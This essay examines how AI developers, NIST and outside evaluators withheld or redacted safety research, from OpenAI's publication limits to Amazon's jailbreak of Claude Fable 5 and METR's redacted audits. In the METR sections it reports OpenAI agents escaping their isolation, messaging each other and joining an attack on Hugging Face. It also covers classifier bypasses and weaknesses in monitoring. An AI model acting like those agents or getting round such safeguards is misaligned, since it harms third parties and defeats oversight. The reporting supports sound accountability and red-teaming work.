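Public dates are enough to establish that the Gemini safety report was late. Google's motive is less clear. It may have been hiding an awkward result, or it may just have been rushing to compete and not finished the report. It had its performance figures ready for the launch, so it apparently gave the safety report a lower priority.

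### Helen Toner and Miles Brundage at OpenAI

The known disputes at OpenAI over unwelcome research go back to 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised board member Helen Toner for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised the company. The dispute became public after the board dismissed Altman that November and he returned within days (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*).

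The paper was already public, so Altman's rebuke did not suppress it. A chief executive can reasonably prefer that directors raise complaints in the boardroom, where he can answer them. But employees who heard about the quarrel had reason to be careful, because if Altman would rebuke someone with the power to dismiss him, a junior researcher could expect little protection.

Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, where he led a team that studied how to prepare for AI with general abilities comparable to a person's. He wrote that the limits on what he could publish had "become too much", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. He blamed OpenAI's prominence, saying that so many people now reviewed its publications from so many angles that he found it hard to write about all the subjects he considered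 important.

Brundage was describing a problem that resembles the unilateralist's curse in reverse, in which any one of several cautious reviewers can stop a paper. This is less sinister than deliberate suppression, and although the result for readers is much the same, the remedy is different. A company can limit how many people have a veto or require them to give written reasons, but neither would do much to stop an executive determined to hide bad news.

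Brundage also left because he expected people to take warnings about AI more seriously from someone outside the industry, since they often dismiss companies' warnings as hype. Meyer suggests he may also have resented losing responsibilities to newly hired senior staff. The parting was friendly, at least in public. Altman commented on a draft of Brundage's announcement, and OpenAI offered him money, computing power and early access to its models for his future research. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to. OpenAI said it was excited to learn from his work, but its published response did not address his complaint about the limits on publishing.

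### OpenAI's economists

When Brundage left, OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its economic researchers under a new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. In December 2025 WIRED cited four anonymous sources who said OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy, such as job losses. They said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of Chatterji's group.

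Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research. He now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to WIRED's sources, he wrote in his farewell message to colleagues of a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces part of the WIRED article, including its description of the message. Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED.

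Later reports differ on how strong his accusation was. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* kept the reference to a tension, but Gizmodo reported that he said the team was "pretty much functioning as" the advocacy arm. eWeek's milder version is closer to WIRED's, and suggests that the economists were under pressure but had not necessarily given in to it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that WIRED obtained. He wrote that he did not think OpenAI should avoid hard subjects, but that it was "an actor in the world" as well as a research institution, and people expected it to take responsibility for the effects of its technology. He argued that it should therefore "build the solutions" as well as raise problems. OpenAI told WIRED that it had only expanded the economic research team's scope.

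Kwon's argument would favour the release of favourable findings if OpenAI made it a condition for publishing research. An economist who finds that AI saves time has no problem to solve and could publish at once, but one who finds that companies are hiring fewer junior programmers might wait a long time for somebody to devise a remedy. A company could therefore release its favourable findings first even if it followed the rule sincerely. It is still fair to ask the company that sells ChatGPT to do something about the jobs ChatGPT replaces. Kwon was also stating a general view, and the memo doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewers applied it to particular papers.

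The group's place in the company is another cause for suspicion. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who made his name handling political scandals for President Bill Clinton. Someone who manages the company's relations with governments has an obvious interest in how its research presents job losses. Chatterji, however, was a former chief economist at the US Department of Commerce, not a publicist. The reporting line gave Lehane an opportunity to influence the research, but it does not show that he did.

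OpenAI has continued to publish economic research. Gizmodo cites its finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. This may be accurate, and people could still be losing their jobs to AI. An employer whose staff each save an hour a day might give them more interesting work or employ fewer of them. Economists would have to follow employers and their staff over time to learn which happens.

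Economists outside OpenAI can study employment from government statistics and company payrolls, but unlike OpenAI, they cannot easily see what people ask ChatGPT to do at work. If OpenAI held back findings based on records of ChatGPT use, nobody else could readily reproduce them, so the loss could be serious. However, the accounts of the dispute describe a general reluctance to publish and do not identify a paper that OpenAI refused to release. A list of the projects that OpenAI's economists started and abandoned would be much better evidence, especially if it recorded what they had found.

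### NIST's unpublished test

NIST, a government agency that doesn't sell chatbots, also left a finished report on AI risks unpublished. It is part of the US Department of Commerce and writes voluntary technical standards for companies. In October 2024, NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a two-day "red teaming" exercise at a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses.

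The organisers had first held an online contest for adults living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled and that the organisers drew the Arlington testers from the 30 highest scorers. The testers worked in two teams and examined products that four companies had volunteered, including Meta's Llama language model and Synthesia's program for generating videos of artificial presenters. One participant's blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, describes meeting staff from NIST, other government bodies and several AI developers at the Arlington event.

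The participants found 139 new ways to get around the products' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. That is between three and five per person, based on Kennedy's figure of 30 participants or The Decoder's estimate of around 40. Without the report, this total for four very different products is hard to interpret, because readers don't know how many attempts failed, how much harm each success could do or which products were weakest.

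The exercise also tested AI 600-1, a framework NIST had published that lists the risks of generative AI and suggests ways to reduce them. The organisers asked the teams to look for failures in six categories of risk drawn from such a list, and then judge how useful the categories were. The Decoder reports that participants found some of NIST's categories too vague to use in practice.

That finding may have mattered more than the 139 weaknesses. The companies could repair the products that had those weaknesses, but any organisation might use the framework to test its own products. If a category is vague, two testers can look at the same chatbot answer and disagree about whether it is a failure. One company may then report fewer failures than another only because it read the category more narrowly. NIST had organised a trial that could have helped it write clearer definitions, but other users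 of the framework never saw the full results.

### Why NIST may have shelved the report

A participant wrote in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025) that the team's report on the weaknesses was never published. The participant gave the date as January 2025 and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. Donald Trump returned to the presidency that month. In August, WIRED cited several people familiar with the matter who said NIST had withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

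If those people are right, officials may have acted on a guess about what the new government would dislike. None of the accounts describes an order from Trump's staff. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Joe Biden, and compared this to earlier political interference with research on climate change and tobacco. That comment supports the claim that officials were politically cautious but weakens the theory that the change of president was decisive.

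One participant also suspected that the report stalled because the new administration was hostile to diversity programmes. Another theory was that the government had lost interest in everyday harms and wanted to focus on whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction. In its AI plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, which gives these theories some support. The Arlington exercise had tested for disinformation, among other problems. But the same plan called for more red teaming of AI systems. It also came out six months after the report stalled, so it is weak evidence of what officials were thinking in January.

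NIST had a legitimate reason to withhold the instructions for bypassing the safeguards, at least until the companies had fixed their products. But it could have removed those instructions and published the rest, including the criticism of the framework, which contained nothing useful to an attacker. The risk of helping attackers therefore doesn't explain why NIST withheld everything, and none of the people who spoke to WIRED is known to have offered that explanation.

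The four companies were among those who most needed the findings, and they probably had them already. Their representatives attended the exercise, so they could have watched the testers defeat their products and started fixing them. The companies' customers had no such chance, and neither did engineers elsewhere, whose products might have the same weaknesses.

In November 2025, under the Trump administration, NIST published a report on a related exercise. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of the programme from which the organisers had recruited the Arlington testers. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications, and the three scenarios involved planning meals, planning travel and avoiding spoilers for television programmes. So NIST had not stopped publishing red-teaming work altogether, though these scenarios were far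 less politically sensitive than disinformation.

The Arlington report has not appeared in the same way. Kennedy and colleagues described the design of the exercise at the same conference a year later, but they left out the results and identified NIST only as an "undisclosed U.S. government partner", although WIRED had already linked NIST to the exercise. The public knows from WIRED that the testers found 139 weaknesses and thought parts of the framework were vague, but other scientists still lack the evidence to check either conclusion.

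### Commercial secrecy, reputation and political caution

The evidence for commercial secrecy is strong, because DeepMind acknowledges that it weighs competition when it decides what to publish. Competition explains why it would delay a paper on a new training method, but it poorly explains why it would block a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, which a company that cared only about beating OpenAI would have been glad to publish. DeepMind's managers may have feared that OpenAI would respond with a paper on Gemini's weaknesses. If companies do avoid exposing each other's flaws for that reason, their customers know less about the products they use.

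There is fairly good evidence that reputation affects decisions about what to publish. Several people at two companies have described this, including Carlini and Brundage, who gave their names. People who leave in frustration are more likely to complain than colleagues whose papers passed without trouble, so interference is probably less common than these accounts suggest. But it would be odd for so many people to invent similar experiences, and Kwon's memo also suggests that OpenAI's managers cared about how the company presented bad news. The evidence that either company buried an important finding is much weaker. Apart from the paper on ChatGPT, the accounts mention hardly any specific work that outsiders could look for.

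Political caution is a plausible explanation for NIST's silence, but the evidence for it is limited to anonymous sources and the timing. It may have played a part at OpenAI too. Greg Brockman, the company's president, is a leading backer of a political fund that regards most AI safety regulation as an obstacle to innovation, and research on job losses could encourage lawmakers to regulate. OpenAI therefore had a possible motive to withhold such research, but no direct evidence shows that this motive influenced the economists' work.

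NIST's case should be the easiest to resolve, because journalists can request a federal agency's emails and drafts under the US Freedom of Information Act, although the agency may withhold some internal deliberations. They have no such right to the records of Google or OpenAI, whose internal messages usually become public only through a leak or a lawsuit like Chatterjee's.

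## A safeguard flaw reported to the government: Claude Fable 5

Google DeepMind reportedly blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile to OpenAI. In June 2026, by contrast, Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard in Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the US government. About a day later the government imposed restrictions that led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all users. Amazon did not publish the finding, so the argument is about which of the developer, the government and other companies should have been told privately, and in what order.

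### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that might help a cyberattack. Amazon found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past such safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

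Accounts differ on how Washington learned of the flaw on 11 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites sources familiar with Amazon who said that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw during a call about something else. White House officials then urged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Sources for Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) described a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials to share a report and at least five other companies also called. Politico reported that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security and that it does not discuss the details.

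The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. Officials said they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to remove the model voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received the order, an export control of the kind governments normally use to keep sensitive technology from going abroad. US rules also treat giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign residents and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

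The government restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*, the government never published the order and has not disclosed how much evidence it required or how a company could appeal.

### When Anthropic learned of the flaw

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", and ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* also reports that Amazon told Anthropic first. But the Miami Herald reports that Amazon went to the Commerce Department rather than directly to Anthropic. None of them gives a date for any notice to Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed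 a report it believed was the basis for the government's decision. It did not say who had supplied the report, or when.

A complaint from the government's side suggests Anthropic had some notice. A source familiar with officials' thinking told Axios that the takedown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated. But the source may have been describing the talks on 12 June, after Jassy's call.

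Amazon probably did tell Anthropic first, though the most detailed account relies partly on sources familiar with Amazon. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and would not have wanted to appear to ambush it. The order of the calls made little practical difference, however. The researchers were testing the model after its release on 9 June, and Jassy spoke to officials on 11 June, so Anthropic had about two days at most before the government knew. The review and repair later took more than two weeks. It is unclear whether Amazon warned Anthropic that it would go to the government.

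### The dispute over severity

Officials maintained that the jailbreak gave access to dangerous hacking abilities. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's level. The commerce secretary's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China or Russia would use the models, according to a Reuters report that Bright Defense relays.

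Some officials had wanted restrictions before Amazon found anything. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, the Washington Post reported, and Anthropic had annoyed officials by adding about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of Mythos users. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a group linked to China had used the same jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised Chinese access in their conversations with the company, and that it blocks its products inside China.

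Anthropic defended itself mainly by testing weaker models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It found that many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The remaining task was to write an exploit demonstration, and all eight models Anthropic named as tested on it could write the same one, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked out of caution.

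This is strong evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak might have produced, since an attacker would not have stopped at those examples. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that distinguish Mythos from other models, but Amazon has not published its report, so most outsiders cannot check. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and found both extraordinarily strong. It is unclear whether anyone at CAISI examined Amazon's claim before the order went out.

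Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standard on disclosing software vulnerabilities, read the report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, and that Fable 5 had done what security teams need a model to do. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. He organised an open letter against the restrictions, which nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Bruce Schneier, a security expert quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), considered Fable an incremental improvement and thought its rivals were at most a few months behind.

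These critics are not entirely impartial. Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and the people who signed the letter wanted their tools back. But they explained their reasons publicly, while the government has asked the public to accept its conclusion without the evidence. Based on what is known, the flaw was real but minor, and recalling both models was disproportionate.

### Coordinated disclosure, for software and for AI

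When a software maker receives a private report under coordinated disclosure, it reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a patch. The maker and the finder agree on a date to publish, often about 90 days after the report. This deadline gives the maker time to fix the flaw but stops it from keeping the report secret indefinitely. If several companies' products share the flaw, a coordinating body may contact them all so that none exposes the others by publishing early.

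A government can take part in this arrangement, usually as a coordinator that helps the maker and the finder reach an agreement. In June the US government could also shut the product down, and it did so within about a day of Jassy's call. Telling officials was still defensible, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the flaw and a cyberattack might have harmed people who had never used Fable 5. But officials needed a way to check the report before acting on it. An executive order of 2 June had provided for a government clearinghouse to sort reports of flaws, but it was still being set up. The Decoder notes that Anthropic had also released Fable 5 before the government's new process for reviewing models was in place. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given several notices of the release date and that nobody had objected.

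Even with a working clearinghouse, the software custom of waiting for a patch before publishing would not have fitted this case neatly, because it assumes that a patch removes the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but a few attempts still get through, and the classifier does nothing about techniques nobody has reported. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A researcher who has promised to wait for the repair therefore has to decide how good a partial repair must be before publishing.

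AI is in one respect easier to repair than ordinary software. Anthropic runs Fable 5 on computers it controls or rents, so a new classifier protects everyone at once, whereas a software company has to wait for customers to install its patch. Developers lack this advantage when anyone can download a model's parameters, because they cannot add a safeguard to copies already on other people's machines.

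Researchers may also struggle to work out whom to tell, since a jailbreak often works on several companies' models. In the Fable case, Anthropic said that other public models found the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. Those models were working properly by their developers' standards, so GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 could produce the same answer and only Fable 5 would have a flaw to report. If the answer itself was dangerous, attackers could still get it from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

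### Reporting channels and protection for testers

Amazon had its own lawyers and a large stake in Anthropic, so it could test Fable 5 with little fear of the consequences. Most outside testers face more risk. Looking for a jailbreak usually means trying to get answers that a company's terms of use forbid, and the company can close the tester's account or threaten to sue.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. To partly address the objection that criminals would call themselves researchers, the proposal has independent bodies, such as universities, vet testers in advance, or lets people appeal against a suspension. Some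 companies already offered legal protection in 2024 but reserved the right to judge good faith themselves, which gave little assurance to researchers whose findings might embarrass them.

A second proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), called for a standard form for flaw reports, so that a developer learns which version of a system failed and how to reproduce the failure. It asked companies to accept reports on a broad range of flaws, with legal protection for those who send them. It also recommended a shared centre to pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect. Such a centre could have sent Amazon's finding to several companies on the same day. It would have had to decide whether to include the Chinese developer of Kimi, and a centre run by the US government might refuse to include it.

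Companies had adopted parts of this by late 2026. In January HackerOne, a website through which companies receive reports of security flaws, published a template safe harbour for AI research that companies can choose to adopt. In July Anthropic opened a programme on the site for reporting jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities. It said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock and promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. None of this obliges a developer to protect testers. Anthropic's programme also covers only one kind of flaw in one model, so someone who finds Fable 5 leaking private data, for example, would need a different channel.

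### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed measure of jailbreak severity. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version on 2 July. The draft uses four criteria to rate a jailbreak from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical).

| Criterion | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
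| Breadth | One technique works for many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of use in an attack | It works at once, with little skill | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores 0 on it rates 0 overall. Otherwise, assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have rated as severe. It would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

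Based on its own account of the tests, Anthropic would give Amazon's jailbreak a zero for capability gain and assess it no further. Officials could answer that existing tools should be compared with everything the jailbreak might have unlocked, including abilities Amazon did not try to reach. The draft does not settle how far assessors should look beyond the examples in a report.

If the scoring continued, breadth would probably score above zero, since the technique exposed several vulnerabilities, but the public evidence does not show how many other tasks it would have worked on. Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple, which helped its argument that Fable 5 had done nothing special but could count against the company on ease of use. Discoverability is harder to judge. A confidential report from Amazon would score zero, but a technique simple enough for others to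 find could get full marks, particularly if officials were right that a group linked to China already had it.

Under the first criterion, a jailbreak's score can fall to zero while the help available to attackers keeps growing, because more abilities count as widely available as rival models improve. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, and a scale that measures each model against the others does not capture that risk. The scale is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it is poorly suited to judging whether the whole industry's products are safe enough.

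Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most, but noted that the company was trying to write rules for the whole industry. Anthropic's partners in drafting those rules also build or sell AI models. A scale that rated most jailbreaks as trivial would suit all of them, so independent testers should have a say in setting the thresholds.

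### Losing a research tool overnight

Security researchers objected to the shutdown mainly because they use these models in their work. Moussouris wrote that professionals were staking their reputations on the view that nothing in Amazon's report justified crippling their defences. Glasswing's partners also lost access to Mythos 5. Stamos feared the shutdown would set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". Developers may now remove useful abilities to avoid a similar order, or release models more slowly. OpenAI staggered the release of its GPT-5.6 models soon afterwards, and Techzine suspected that the Fable affair had frightened the company.

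The return of Fable 5 did not fully restore what researchers had lost. When the new classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so an experiment that began on 10 June might give different results in July even with identical prompts. Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding bugs while the bugs remain in the software. The affair also gives testers a reason not to report flaws. A scientist who finds a small flaw in a model she relies on now has to consider that if her private report is passed on to the wrong official, she and everyone else in her field could lose the model that same day.

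## Outside evaluators and the companies' right to redact their reports

Amazon's researchers could test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it to the public. Outside evaluators need a company's permission to test an unreleased model or to read the company's records of what its AI agents do on its own computers. That permission usually comes with conditions on what the evaluators may publish.

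METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, without their developer's involvement, according to the list of past evaluations in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR can test a model this way only after its release, when people are already using it. It worked in partnership with the developers on other models, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7. In the forum post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early trials with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as informal, and called for formal arrangements with commitments on access.

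METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. It also depends on their cooperation, which a company that dislikes one report can refuse for the next.

Companies have also cut material from METR's reports. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote on a forum that an earlier review of OpenAI's work was missing some longer extracts from a model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances, and some background on an interim report. He repeated the point, made in the review's note on independence, that none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Several of METR's reports from 2026 open with a statement about redactions, and how much a reader can conclude from these statements depends on their exact wording.

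### Four agreements from 2026

In May METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved what METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

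METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, examines an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the report, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages during a hacking test in July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days investigating at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work.

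METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test having evaluators work inside the company. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had people accompany the researchers, and the devices it lent them never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October.

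Also in October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of its latest risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

| Arrangement | What the company could stop or cut | What the evaluators could tell readers about cuts |
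|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, published in May | Any private information about itself. It could also leave the project without METR naming it. | Whether any cut was important to METR's conclusions |
| Hugging Face inquiry, August | Any private information except the general scope and terms | What kind of thing was missing, in words agreed with OpenAI, and whether any important cut remained undescribed |
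| OpenAI pilot, October | Sensitive information in the summary. The full report stayed private. | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report, October | Any passage, or the whole review | That Anthropic had cut nothing |

### What readers can conclude from each statement

In its May statement, METR promised that, except where the report noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This did not rule out less important redactions. METR said it noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. The companies did remove some interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not mark where.

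A company could also withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not have told the public. Four companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth took part and left because it disliked what METR was finding.

METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced the report. It was slow to contest redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so customers could not use the report to choose the safest one. A reader commented beneath METR's summary that the evaluator depends on the relationship more than the company depends on the evaluation.

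The August statement similarly said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The report notes several cuts. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. METR also replaced part of one agent's name and left out some figures about the length of the records. Readers can therefore see roughly what they are missing, and they probably lost more of the agents' exact wording than of the facts because of the limit on extracts.

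METR has promised to qualify the statement at the top of such a report if OpenAI cuts an important finding and refuses to let METR describe the cut. An unqualified statement therefore means that, in METR's judgement, this did not happen. The pilot's summary gives no such assurance, because METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. They would have had to keep quiet even if OpenAI had removed their most alarming conclusion. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

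Such a promise also gives the evaluator some bargaining power. If a company will not let METR describe an important cut, METR puts a warning at the top of the report, and readers may imagine something worse than the truth. In August, METR and OpenAI agreed on wording. If METR keeps to the practice, readers would have reason to be suspicious of a future report without a statement.

The August promise did not cover subtler influence. METR changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of its report in response to OpenAI's comments. It also acknowledged worrying, while drafting and negotiating redactions, that it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot tell whether an earlier draft sounded more alarming.

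OpenAI had some reason to want stricter terms for the pilot, because a detailed account of weaknesses in its monitoring might help someone exploit them. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. The risk justifies removing the details, but it does not justify preventing the evaluators from disclosing that OpenAI had removed something. OpenAI accepted such disclosure in the Hugging Face inquiry, which it hosted during the same weeks.

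### The examples Anthropic withheld

Jurkovic and colleagues made the firmest statement of the four, writing that "No redactions were made to our review". They added that they had clarified some wording and made other minor changes during Anthropic's check of the text, but had not changed any conclusions. Because there were no cuts, readers do not have to trust METR's judgment of whether the cuts were important. But Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, and the public might then never have heard of it.

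Anthropic's 186-page public report raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic and colleagues thought "low" was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have blocked that criticism but did not, which suggests that it did not use its veto to protect its reputation in this case.

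They also disclosed that examples missing from the public version had led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This disclosure is useful even without the examples, because it gives readers reason to trust the monitoring less than they would from the rest of the public report. It reveals no trade secret and would be of little help to an attacker. Readers still cannot judge how serious the examples were, or whether another evaluator would have reached the same conclusion.

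METR could find this difference only because it had both versions of the report. If Anthropic had left a problem out of both, METR would have needed to look at the company's records to notice it. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in March, it also saw material that Anthropic had kept from the public, and assessed whether the cuts were reasonable.

### Whether the Hugging Face inquiry was independent

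Investigators did see such records in the Hugging Face inquiry, but critics argued that the inquiry was not independent because OpenAI had too much control over it. OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in by agents into its own infrastructure, and its plans to prevent a repeat. It also supplied the evidence and could redact the report.

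The investigators could not run new experiments on the unreleased model that was mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone from checking how the model would have behaved in slightly different circumstances.

Critics also pointed to money. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free during the inquiry. METR could not keep the credits as profit, and it needed AI to read more than a thousand very long records. But a nonprofit that relies on a company for that much help would find its next investigation much harder if the company refused to provide it again.

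Defenders replied that OpenAI had let the investigators in voluntarily and could have published only its own account. The investigators were originally going to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back for two more when they had questions about how it had assembled the data, and for another two after they complained that the data was incomplete. By the end they had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, with the agents' reasoning unedited. A company determined to hide what the agents had done would be unlikely to keep adding evidence.

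Companies also have real trade secrets to protect. A model's unedited reasoning may show competitors how its developer trained it, so a company might refuse access altogether if evaluators could publish whatever they liked. METR's worry about discouraging companies reflects this risk. But the same worry lets any company press for milder reports by hinting that it might not cooperate again.

The inquiry was more independent in its conclusions than in its scope. The investigators formed their own view of what the agents did in July, based on a large amount of evidence, and readers have good reason to believe them. They did not examine whether OpenAI had been careless or whether its repairs were adequate, questions whose answers could have embarrassed the company more. METR listed these exclusions in its report, so anyone who cites the inquiry as a general endorsement of OpenAI's safety is misusing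 it.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It would instead show the information to evaluators, who would publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

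Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly dispute those redactions as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

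These terms are better for readers than any of the four earlier arrangements. In the October review, METR could report that Anthropic had cut nothing, but only because Anthropic had allowed the review to be published. Under the new terms, METR can also tell the public that a particular cut was unjustified. A company that used the trade-secret rule to hide an embarrassing finding would risk a public dispute with the evaluators who had seen it.

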